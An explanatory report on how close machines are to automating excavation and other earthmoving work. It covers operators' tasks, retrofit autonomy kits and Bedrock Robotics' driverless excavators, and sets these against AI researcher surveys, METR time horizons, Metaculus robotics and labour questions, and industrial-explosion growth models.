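# What AI capability forecasts imply for the automation of excavation and other heavy machine work

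## What does digging with a machine involve, and what counts as automating it?

Earthmoving machines dig, push, load and carry soil and rock. An excavator digs with a bucket on a jointed arm, then turns its upper body to dump the load. A bulldozer pushes material with a wide blade, a wheel loader scoops it from a pile, and a haul truck carries it away. A motor grader trims a surface to its final height. Contractors use these machines to prepare ground for roads, buildings and pipes. Mining companies use larger versions to uncover and move ore.

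The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Equipment Operators*, a US government job guide, reports about 539,500 operator jobs in 2024, at a median wage of $28.04 an hour. Some operators learn on the job and others serve an apprenticeship of three or four years. People often take a forecast of human-level AI to mean that machines will soon do physical work like this too. Whether that follows depends on what operators do and what would count as a machine doing it instead.

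### An excavator operator's day

An excavator operator's work begins before the machine moves. Australia's national training standard for the job, *Conduct civil construction excavator operations*, includes inspection, fault finding, scheduled maintenance and written maintenance records. To know what to dig, the operator also has to read a grading plan (a drawing of the heights the finished ground should have) and match it to stakes in the dirt or to a GPS display. US safety law, in OSHA's *Specific Excavation Requirements*, requires a "competent person", who need not be the operator, to inspect any excavation that workers may enter. The inspector checks for signs that the walls could cave in, before work starts and again after every rainstorm.

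Digging repeats a short routine called the dig cycle, in which the machine fills its bucket, lifts and swings the load, dumps it, and swings back. Good operators set up the work to make each cycle efficient. Caterpillar's *TIPS FOR DIGGING AND TRENCHING WITH YOUR CAT® EXCAVATOR* recommends a broad, stable platform, with the digging in front or behind and the dumping to the side. The stick, the outer section of the arm, works best as it moves from about 35 to 45 degrees off vertical back to vertical, and the bucket should be full by the end of that stroke.

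The timing of the digging cycle is very regular. *ESTIVATE* (2000), a statistical model of excavators in British construction, predicted cycle time from just the weight of the machine, the depth of the dig and the angle of the swing, which together accounted for 88% of the variation. The model predicts how long a trained operator takes, but it doesn't explain how the operator fills the bucket when the soil resists differently from one pass to the next.

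In mass excavation, where the job is just to move a large volume of material, the operator repeats these cycles for hours. Loading trucks is harder because each truck parks in a slightly different position and has a driver in it. Anyone on foot must stay clear of the truck and never stand under the bucket.

Much of the work of trenching near buried pipes happens away from the machine's controls. The OSHA rule requires the employer to find the estimated position of pipes and cables before digging starts, and to ask the utility owners to locate them. When the digging gets close, the crew must safely establish the exact position, often with a small test hole. Once a pipe is exposed, someone must protect or support it.

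This often goes wrong. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Underground Utility Damage Worsened in 2025* reports 221,717 cases of damage to buried lines in the United States and Canada that year, from digging of every kind. In about half of them, nobody had notified the call centre that arranges the marking, or the marks were missing or wrong. In another 14.8%, the people digging had checked the marks but failed to keep their distance. Finer control of the bucket could help with that 14.8%, but it would do little to protect lines that nobody had marked.

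Grading to a set height requires more precision than mass excavation, which aims to move a large volume of earth. The operator trims the surface in successive passes, checking the height against a stake or a screen between them, sometimes with a co-worker giving hand signals.

People on foot complicate this work. According to HSE's *Excavators*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, most deaths involving excavators are of people working nearby rather than drivers. The machine reverses into them, traps them against a wall as it swings, or hits them with the bucket. HSE calls for barriers around the machine, at least half a metre of clearance when it swings in a tight space, and a marshaller to direct both the excavator and pedestrians. Workers can't always stay clear of the machine, partly because excavators are also used as cranes. The Hong Kong Labour Department's *Struck by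 Slewing Excavator* describes a death on a foundation site in February 2025. A worker had just unhooked a metal cage from the excavator when the machine swung and its bucket hit the worker.

The rest of the day goes on swapping attachments, connecting hydraulic hoses, checking fuel and moving the machine to the next site. O*NET, a US government database of occupations, scores the importance of 26 tasks under *Operating Engineers and Other Construction Equipment Operators*. Locating underground services (87) and repairing and maintaining equipment (85) score slightly higher than loading and moving dirt, rocks and other materials (83). Of the workers surveyed, 45% said they spend less than half their time sitting. The category is broad (it includes people who run pumps and compressors) and the scores measure importance, not hours, so we can't use them to work out what share of a shift is digging.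 But these figures suggest that a machine able to dig perfectly would still leave much of the occupation's work to be done.

The work divides roughly into repetitive and varied tasks. The repetitive tasks are mass excavation and truck loading, which repeat the same cycle, move a large volume and allow a loose tolerance. The varied tasks are trenching around pipes, fine grading, lifting, working among a crew and looking after the machine. Companies that automate excavators have openly started with the repetitive tasks. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco firm whose excavators began digging with empty cabs in 2026, is concentrating on repeated, high-volume earthmoving rather than smaller or more regulated jobs, according to Plant & Equipment's *Bedrock Puts Fully Autonomous Cat Excavators To Work*. In *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026), the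 firm's chief technology officer, Kevin Peterson, describes the current scope as early earthwork, foundation preparation and "rough cuts ahead of more detailed work."

### Construction sites and open-pit mines

Much of the evidence on automated heavy machines comes from mines, which are easier to automate than construction sites. One company can run an open pit for years, with trucks repeating the same routes. On a construction site, the work itself changes the shape of the site, several contractors share the ground, and the excavator may stay for only a few days or weeks.

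In the same occupational survey, 31% of construction operators said they work so close to other people that they are nearly touching, and 46% said they work at arm's length. Among O*NET's *Excavating and Loading Machine and Dragline Operators, Surface Mining*, 20% said arm's length and 28% said there is nobody within 100 feet. Mine operators also spend more time seated, with 42% sitting continually or almost continually, against 23% in construction. A mistake they could not easily correct would be extremely serious, according to 95% of construction operators but 53% of those in mines. These are differences of degree, since mine operators also follow hand signals, replace bucket teeth and clear up slides of mud.

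Isolation makes it practical to set aside an area for self-driving heavy machines. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), an international safety standard for these machines, defines such an area as an "autonomous operating zone", with a physical or electronic system that controls who and what may enter. (A second edition, ISO (2019), has since replaced it.) A mine can put a boundary round a haul road and keep it there. On a street where a crew is replacing a water main, the boundary would have to move with the trench, and people would have to cross it to lay the pipe.

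Most operators work on the harder side of this divide. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, specialty trade contractors employ 29% of construction equipment operators, heavy and civil engineering firms another 29%, and local governments 14%. Mining, quarrying and oil and gas extraction together employ 5%. The 5% figure understates mining, because the official classification treats operators of surface-mine excavators as a separate occupation. Even so, a driverless mine does not represent the whole trade.

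### From machine guidance to driverless operation

There are several steps between a person pulling levers and an empty cab, and the industry's terms for them are confusing and inconsistent. The Association of Equipment Manufacturers' *Levels of Autonomy for Non-Road Equipment* (2025) defines six levels, from 0 (a plain excavator with no automated functions) to 5 (a machine that finishes its task with no supervision). The table lists four plainer terms alongside those levels.

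| Step | What the software does | Where the person is | Manufacturers' level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guidance | Shows the bucket or blade against the design, or steers part of its motion | In the cab, driving | 1–2 |
| Remote operation | Relays pictures and commands | Elsewhere, driving | 3 |
| Supervised autonomy | Drives the machine | In the cab or close by, ready to take over | 3 |
| Driverless operation | Drives the machine | Out of the cab, perhaps monitoring or setting tasks | 4–5 |

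Machine guidance is already an ordinary product. In its simplest form, a screen shows the operator how far the bucket is from the planned surface, while more active versions intervene in how the arm moves. GX Contractor's *The State of the Autonomous Construction Industry* describes an automatic mode for excavators from Trimble, a maker of positioning equipment, in which the software shares control of the arm with the operator. Caterpillar's *Cat® Excavators* lists a virtual floor, ceiling and walls that the arm will not cross, though the floor protects a buried pipe only if someone knows how deep the pipe is. ISO counts even "auto-dig" as machine guidance because the operator keeps overall control and sole responsibility for safety, so an excavator that fills its own bucket is not yet autonomous by the standard's definition.

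In remote operation, a person still drives the machine, but from outside it. Autodesk's *Driverless dozers and the dawn of autonomous vehicle technology in construction* shows an operator in a trailer about 300 feet from a large Caterpillar bulldozer, working from its camera feeds. The manufacturers' scale places remote excavator operation at level 3, above automatic grade control, which is a little odd because a remotely driven excavator may involve no automated judgement. Remote operation makes the work less dangerous for the operator and may also change their commute.

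Under supervised autonomy, software drives the machine while a person stands ready to take over. Bedrock worked this way for about a year before it took people out of the cabs. During that time, its excavators loaded dump trucks driven by people on a 130-acre factory site in Arizona. Anyone reading a press release has to check where the person was, because the term's meaning varies. The manufacturers' association uses "supervised autonomy" for its level 4, where the supervisor is passive and may be off the machine. Other firms, including Teleo, use it as a brand. New England Construction quotes Teleo's head about its product of that name, which the company designed to keep operators involved.

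Driverless operation means that nobody is in the cab. Haul trucks began operating this way well before excavators, first in mines and more recently at a stone quarry in Virginia. People still have a role in the work. At Bedrock's sites, a manager sets the initial plan, and the excavator stops if a person or object comes too close, Construction Dive reported in August 2026. A machine that gets stuck sends a request for help. ISO's definition of autonomous mode allows some of this involvement, since an operator may supply a destination as long as nobody needs to take control during the defined operation.

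Most of the newer companies automate these steps with a retrofit kit, a set of sensors, computers and control links that they add to an existing machine so that software can drive it. Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test* describes Bedrock's kit as a rack on the cab roof with lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), GPS, inertial sensors that track the machine's motion, and eight cameras, plus a computer inside the cab. The engine, arm and bucket stay as they were. Kits appeal to contractors because they don't have to wait for their fleets to wear out before automating. Bedrock advertises same-day installation on existing fleets, but that may not be available in practice yet. Peterson told Oitzman in August 2026 that the company was deploying only new machines that it had outfitted and tested at its headquarters, and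 that he expected to be running on partners' equipment by the end of the year.

A kit also replaces only the part of the operator that sits in the seat. It has no hands to couple a hydraulic hose.

### Four different claims

News that "robots can now dig" may mean any of four things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that a robot can do the task once. A video settles it, provided nobody was driving remotely.

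A stronger claim is that the robot does the task reliably, through whole shifts, in rain and dust, on sites its makers have not seen. This is demanding because the work cycle is so short. Caterpillar's *Get More Wheel Loader Productivity* treats 27 to 33 seconds as a reasonable basic cycle for a wheel loader with a competent operator on smooth ground. At 30 seconds a cycle, a machine working eight hours without a break completes 960 cycles. If it succeeded 99% of the time, it would fail nearly ten times a shift, and at 99.9% it would fail about once. The cost of each failure matters as much as the number of failures, because a half-empty bucket costs almost nothing but a stoppage that leaves six trucks queuing is expensive.

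Another claim is that the robot does the work more cheaply than a person. This depends on the price of the equipment, how fast it digs, and the cost of the people who watch and rescue the machine and take over the operator's other chores. The robot doesn't necessarily have to match a good operator. A slower machine might save money on a remote site where skilled operators are scarce and expensive, but might lose money near a city with plenty of them.

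The broadest claim is that robots do most of the world's machine digging. The measure is robots' share of all the earth that machines move, including in street trenches and back gardens, so one successful site hardly changes it.

Bedrock's Arizona project shows how much these can differ. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Moves Earth With Autonomous Excavators* reports that the machines had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards on a job planned to move about 700,000, and made up about 10% of excavator use there. Bedrock said this demonstrated commercial viability. The project is good evidence that the machines can load trucks, and some evidence that they can keep doing it. But they were working under human supervision, and the article gives no cost per cubic yard, so the claim that they work cheaply rests mostly on the company's word. About a year later, with no one in the cabs, Bedrock said its first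 machines were approaching human productivity, and The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* still listed reliability as an open question.

Forecasts about general AI usually give a date by which AI systems will be able to do something. If perception and judgement are the main limits on robot excavators, better AI could bring forward the first demonstration of a new task, and probably reliable performance too. Cost and market share also depend on wages, equipment prices, safety rules and how long contractors keep their old machines, which an AI forecast may not cover. Which of the four claims does a date for human-level AI support, and how strongly?

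## Do forecasts of human-level AI cover physical work?

Most forecasts of human-level AI don't cover physical work. Surveys of AI researchers define human-level AI broadly enough to include digging, but the researchers' answers are hard to reconcile with one another. The forecasts with the earliest dates are about writing software. A few forecasting questions concern robots and construction jobs, and the one closest to excavation is about building a house.

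### The surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report on the third survey in a series that began in 2016. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them answered, a response rate of 15%.

Their main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

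A smaller group answered a question about the full automation of labour. In that question, an occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. The exception for jurors and the instruction about feasibility apply here too.

Driving an excavator is a task and excavator operator is an occupation, so both definitions cover digging. They exclude a machine with a remote driver, because it isn't "unaided", and one that digs well but costs twice as much as a human worker. But neither definition requires anyone to buy the machines, so HLMI could arrive while people still dig nearly all the world's trenches.

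The table gives the year in which each survey's combined forecast reached a 10% or 50% chance.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | Answers | Full automation, 10% | Full automation, 50% | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 259 | 2036 | 2138 | 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 461 | 2050 | 2164 | 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 1,714 | 2037 | 2116 | 774 |

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019, with slightly different wording, and their respondents' combined 50% date was also 2060.

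These dates are not the answers of a typical respondent. Each person in the 2023 survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to them. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI has arrived by year t, and so on up to person N, the combined forecast is the average of all the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

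The published date, 2047, is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. It depends heavily on how the question was asked. The combined answer was 17 years away among people who were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away among those who were given years and asked for probabilities. The published date weights the two groups equally.

HLMI requires machines to manage every task, so excavation can't come later than HLMI, but it could come much earlier. If the combined forecast is coherent, there is at least a 50% chance that machines will be able to dig better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the chance might be 95%. Somebody who expected driverless excavators in 2030 and robot nurses in 2047 would give the same date for HLMI as somebody who expected excavators to come last, in 2047.

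### Why two similar questions got such different answers

That ceiling is reliable only if respondents understood the question, and their answers on full automation cast doubt on that. Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it's hard to see what would stop them from doing every job. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close, but they were 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and 104 years apart in the 2022 survey.

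Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap. The questions differed in more than the word "occupation". Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to give dates for four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may bring difficulties to mind and lead respondents to give later dates. The HLMI question didn't ask about particular jobs first. It also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which the full automation question didn't, so some of the gap could come from respondents allowing for disruption.

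Some respondents may also have given the date when they expected automation to happen, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Another suggestion from the researchers, more important for excavation, is that people may picture physical work when they think about an occupation but not when they think about a task. If so, 2047 is partly a date for desk work, and automated digging could become feasible later than that.

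One result from the survey suggests that physical work is at most part of the reason forecasts put full automation in the next century. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. The sciences got 77, healthcare practitioners 56, management 49, and arts, entertainment and media 39. No building trade or machine-operating job is in the top five. If physical work were the reason for the late dates, plumbers and builders should appear more often. This evidence is fairly weak, because healthcare practitioners include surgeons, whose work is also physical, and AI researchers may find it easiest to think of jobs like their own.

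The survey that gives 2047 also gives 2116, in answer to a question whose wording fits a machine operator's job at least as well. Anyone who cites 2047 as a date for robot excavators should therefore explain why they prefer it to 2116.

### The survey's physical milestones

Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks, which are less ambiguous because each description spells out the job. Each respondent considered four, so every task received around 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs would need less than a year to get a machine to do it. This standard is easier to meet than HLMI because the machine doesn't have to be cheap.

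Four of the tasks need a robot body. In the combined forecast, three of them had at least a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years: folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee, assembling any LEGO set with non-specialised hardware, and beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets on two legs.

The fourth task is installing the electrical wiring in a new home. The machine would get a one-sentence description of the job and whatever a human electrician would know about the house, and would have to finish without further help. Respondents gave this a 50% chance within 17 years, or by about 2040.

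Wiring is the only construction job among the 39 tasks, and none of them involves earthmoving. Wiring is varied manual work, like trenching around buried pipes, so its forecast date of 2040 is a poor guide to a repetitive job such as loading trucks in an open pit.

The survey's dates are also three years old, and at least one was far too late. The researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and to be able to wire a house well before then. In September 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month.

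That miss could mean that the researchers were too cautious about everything, in which case the wiring date is probably too late as well. Or AI may have advanced faster in mathematics than on building sites. These two explanations have very different implications for excavation, and one solved mathematics problem isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

### Forecasts about work at a computer

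Many newer forecasts start from measurements of what AI models can do, mostly in software. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and estimates how a model's chance of success changes with the time a task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The figures in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from over a hundred software tasks.

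The length of tasks that AI models can complete is doubling faster than before. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months over six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

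If AI can complete a 27-hour software task, that doesn't necessarily mean it is ready for three shifts of digging, because longer jobs aren't harder in the same way on a building site. A long software task is usually hard because it involves many different decisions, and an early mistake can spoil everything built on it. In a shift of mass excavation, the operator repeats the same short cycle hundreds of times, so doubling the shift would tire a person more but wouldn't require new skills.

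A 50% success rate is also far too low for a machine working near people and trucks. METR (2026) warns that a 50% time horizon doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task to AI, because some tasks aren't worth automating below a success rate of 98% or more. Even 98% might be poor for digging, because an excavator working in 30-second cycles would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift.

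METR adds that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. An AI might need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, so each one takes a person more work to fix. The same could easily be true of a driverless excavator whose supervisor has to work out from a screen why it has stopped.

The time horizon method isn't limited to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses a rougher version that can work from overall success rates instead of results for each task. On METR's own tasks, its estimates were within a factor of two of the original method's. To estimate a time horizon for earthmoving, someone would need a standard set of digging jobs, with times for good operators and success rates for robots.

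The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group used to base the date on METR's time horizons, but it wasn't clear how long a horizon would meet the definition. In 2026 it added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the group weights most heavily, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

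The simplest version of the uplift calculation assumes that u − 1, where u is the uplift, doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast (u = 2), that u − 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up (u = 20). On these estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months.

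Kokotajlo got similar dates by comparing real events with the AI 2027 scenario. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. One colleague expects it later, giving a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Overall, the 2026 revisions moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. All of these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

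None of the three methods uses any data about robots. The group defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all *cognitive* tasks. Such an AI could presumably read a grading plan and decide where the trucks should park, but the definition doesn't require it to be able to uncover a gas pipe without breaking it.

AI companies' own predictions often have the same limit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. He meant a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do what a remote worker can do through a computer. It would have no body, though it could control existing robots and laboratory equipment. An excavator with a retrofit kit might count as such equipment. But Amodei was predicting the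 model's intelligence, not whether it could dig quickly, safely or cheaply.

### Forecasts about robots and construction jobs

Some forecasts of general AI include a physical test. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a question on when the first general AI system will arrive. According to the copy on Longterm Wiki, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to identify it as a machine, and must also have general robotic capabilities, such as assembling a scale-model car from instructions. The combined estimate was April 2033 in an earlier copy from February 2026, and September 2032 a month later. Assembling a model car is a fair test of careful handling, but it doesn't test whether a system can dig through material that resists the tool, such as wet clay.

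Metaculus also has a ten-question series on robotics, named after the research group Epoch AI. The question closest to construction is when general-purpose robots will "be able to build a small house on their own". On 5 December 2026 the estimate was August 2032, from only 16 forecasters. In June, the estimate for *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, from 19 forecasters. The other robotics questions listed with the house question cover household robots, company valuations, drone deliveries, robot parts, manufacturing investment and military machines, and none concerns excavation or mining.

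Metaculus forecasters are much more optimistic than the researchers surveyed in 2023. They expect robots to build a whole house in about 2032, whereas the researchers expected a robot to be able to wire one in about 2040. Part of the difference may come from the three years of AI progress between the two forecasts, and part from the tiny number of Metaculus forecasters. Epoch AI found that present-day robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, and that most demonstrations used robots tuned to specific tasks in specific settings.

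Even a good forecast for house-building robots would be a poor guide to when excavators will be automated. Building a house takes hands and the skills of several trades. An excavator is already built for digging, so its software only has to learn one kind of work. In 2026, Bedrock had excavators digging with no one in the cab, while the house-building robot was still about six years away by the forecasters' estimate.

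Metaculus's Labor Automation Tournament covers construction more directly, but its forecasts are about employment rather than what machines can do. Forecasters predict the percentage change from 2025 in the number of people working in an occupation in the United States. According to Metaculus's *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, official employment figures will determine the correct answers.

For construction workers, the median forecast in Metaculus (2026) on 5 December was a rise of 2.5% by 2030, followed by a fall to 0.7% below the 2025 level by 2035. The 2035 forecast is highly uncertain, with the middle half of the combined forecast running from a fall of 16% to a rise of 12%. Six months earlier, the 2035 median had been a rise of 4.7%. The number of forecasters on that question has since grown from 29 to 48, so new forecasters may account for some of the shift. For comparison, the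 December median for software developers was a fall of about 10% by 2035.

A nearly flat forecast for construction jobs doesn't necessarily mean that robots won be unable to do them. In a comment on Metaculus' *Construction Workers*, the professional forecaster Nathan Metzger sees "a good chance" that AI-powered robots will be able to do all of these jobs by 2035. Metzger also expects an AI boom to need more physical infrastructure, which would create more construction work. Yann Riviere, another professional forecaster, thinks that chatbots will affect construction jobs only at the margin and that robotics is what matters.

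Employment could therefore hold steady while machines take over much of the digging, as long as there is enough other building work. The category also covers much more than excavation. Riviere's comment mentions electricians and plumbers, so even a large fall in the number of excavator operators might barely change the total.

Metaculus reports that forecasters expect robots to begin displacing more warehouse workers by 2035, although studies of exposure to AI rate that work as low risk. The forecasters still expect people to be working in the building trades in 2050. As of February 2025, the median forecast for that year in Metaculus' *What percentage of the US workforce will be in building maintenance* (2022), which also covers construction trades, was about 5%, based on only 13 forecasters.

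The table puts the forecasts side by side. The survey dates are for a 50% chance.

| Forecast | What it measures | Date or latest value | Does it cover physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | Yes, by its wording |
| Full automation of labour, Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | Yes, by its wording |
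| House wiring, Grace and colleagues | A leading lab could build a robot that wires a new home | About 2040 | Yes, but not digging |
| Time horizon, Kinniment and colleagues | Length of task that AI completes half the time | Up to 27 hours in November 2026 | No, largely software |
| Automated Coder, AI Futures Project | AI worth more to a leading lab's coding than its human engineers | Mid-2027 to early 2028 on Kokotajlo's comparison with AI 2027 | No |
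| "Powerful AI", Amodei | Expert-level work through a computer | As early as 2026 | Only by controlling existing machines |
| General AI, Metaculus | Turing test, robotics and other conditions | September 2032, as of March 2026 | Yes, assembling a model |
| House-building robots, Metaculus | General-purpose robots can build a small house alone | August 2032 | Yes, but no question about excavators |
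| Construction jobs, Metaculus | Change in number of US workers since 2025 | −0.7% by 2035 | Indirectly, through employment |

A forecast's definition of AI could cover digging without mentioning excavators. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient AI" that needs no human labour because robots run its mines and factories. Forecasting such robots from the arrival of an Automated Coder requires a further argument about how quickly better software leads to better machines.

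## Why do some forecasters expect physical automation soon after human-level AI and others decades later?

Forecasters who expect robots to take over physical work soon after human-level AI think that today's machines mainly lack good control, which AI would supply. Those who expect a delay of decades think that robots also need better hands, cheaper repairs and a lot of help from people. The arguments about reliability, repairs and human help apply to excavators too, but most of the argument about hands doesn't, because an excavator already has the hardware it needs to dig.

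### From remote work to robots

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues for the early date in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses AGI to mean an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and he doesn't think current systems are close to it. But he argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs demand many of the same skills. For example, a mechanical engineer has to reason about shapes and forces, and an animator has to predict how things move.

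Binder also argues that the machines are already good enough for skilled work. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build structures underwater and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If crude hardware can do skilled work under a competent controller, companies will want to build a lot more of it once AI can control it.

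This argument fits heavy machinery better than most physical work. The bulldozer operator who drove the machine from a trailer was doing a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could do that one too. However, people who forecast the automation of remote work usually have office jobs in mind. An AI could do all of those without being able to react in the moment after a bucket hits a boulder, since a machine operator often can't stop to think the way an engineer can.

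Binder's examples of recent progress don't fully close this gap. Language models now run robot arms and fly drones, and other AI systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. But these other systems learned from recordings of people operating machines remotely. Their success is good evidence that AI training methods work on robots, but weaker evidence that an AI trained for office work would pick up such skills by itself.

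The rest of the argument is about cost. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour, it saves $5,040 a week and pays for itself in about six weeks. On a building site with a 40-hour week, it would save $1,200 a week and pay for itself in 25 weeks. That is still quick, but both estimates leave out repairs and the wages of anyone who supervises the robot.

### What the growth figures assume

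Binder then asks how fast an economy could grow once machines did all the work. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, might list electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

In a simplified example, a country has $100 billion of factories, mines and machines. After replacing the materials they use up and whatever wears out, they produce new factories, mines and machines at a rate of $60 billion a year. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.6, or about 1.2 years. Real economies can't do this today because new factories need new workers, who can't be manufactured.

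With around 400 industries, the same calculation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. Ax is the materials that production uses up, Dx is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B is the stock of equipment and buildings that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. The growth rate is g, so gBx is the equipment and buildings added each year. John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest g that such an economy can sustain.

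Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds complications one at a time. The figures in the table are for plants that run day and night and stop only for things like maintenance.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | About 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a realistic cost | 0.79 | About 11 months |
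| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 1 year |
| Equipment and buildings take time to finish | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Today's economy couldn't start growing this fast immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then about two years to double again. In the fastest-growing economy, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. That much construction would require a lot of earthmoving, and the robot workforce Binder describes includes self-driving excavators and cranes.

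But the calculation isn't evidence that those excavators will exist, because Binder assumes that machines have already replaced human labour and so leaves it out of the equation. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he says he is assuming that the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is complete. He accepts that economists who predict slow growth could be right that full automation won't happen, but calls this "a claim about technology rather than economics."

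Vasco Grilo made a similar point when sharing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. Grilo thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. For excavation, the growth figures are useful mainly as a measure of the reward for automating. If software could run every machine in the supply chain, owners would have a huge incentive to build more of them. The claim that software will be able to do so depends on the premise about remote work.

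### People working under AI direction

Human-level AI could change earthmoving before robots do. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, describes three stages of industrial change: AI directs human workers, then robots replace those workers and build more robots, and eventually microscopic machines do the building.

The note gives three reasons to expect AI to automate physical tasks after cognitive ones. Physical tasks are more varied, companies have much less data on how people do them, and physical work involves frictions that work on a computer doesn't. These are also reasons to doubt that an AI able to do remote work would immediately be good at controlling robots.

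In the first stage, a worker might wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI watches and gives advice. The note estimates that output could rise about tenfold. Individual workers would become about twice as productive, better-run organisations would triple output, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. The last factor is questionable because it assumes that people who have lost office jobs will be able and willing to do manual work.

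On an earthworks site, an AI could plan where trucks queue, warn a new operator about a marked gas line, and detect that the trench is drifting off its design. The excavator would still have a driver, so this would count as machine guidance at most. AI might also delay driverless excavators if former office workers compete for operators' jobs, because wages could fall and replacing operators would then save less. Binder instead expects investors to compete for construction workers in the early years, which would raise wages and make driverless machines more attractive.

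For the second stage, Forethought estimates that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. One of its methods uses American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about half as much value as its physical capital was worth. That implies a doubling time of roughly two years. Running factories at night and managing them better with AI might cut this to a year or less. Like Binder's figures, this estimate starts from the point when AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies.

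### Self-sufficient AI and an earthworks crew

Ajeya Cotra wrote in January 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter about the future of AI, that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. By self-sufficient AI, she means a population of AI systems, with the machines and buildings they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself if every human died. That would require robots to mine quartz for computer chips, build power stations and repair everything that broke.

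Cotra also describes how AI could get from writing software to running mines, a step that forecasts like the Automated Coder leave out. Later in 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that AI systems could make progress in AI research without people in the next couple of years, and that within roughly three more years people would only slow them down. The resulting AI could learn a new skill, including mining or operating a robot, from orders of magnitude less data than current systems need. She thinks the remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

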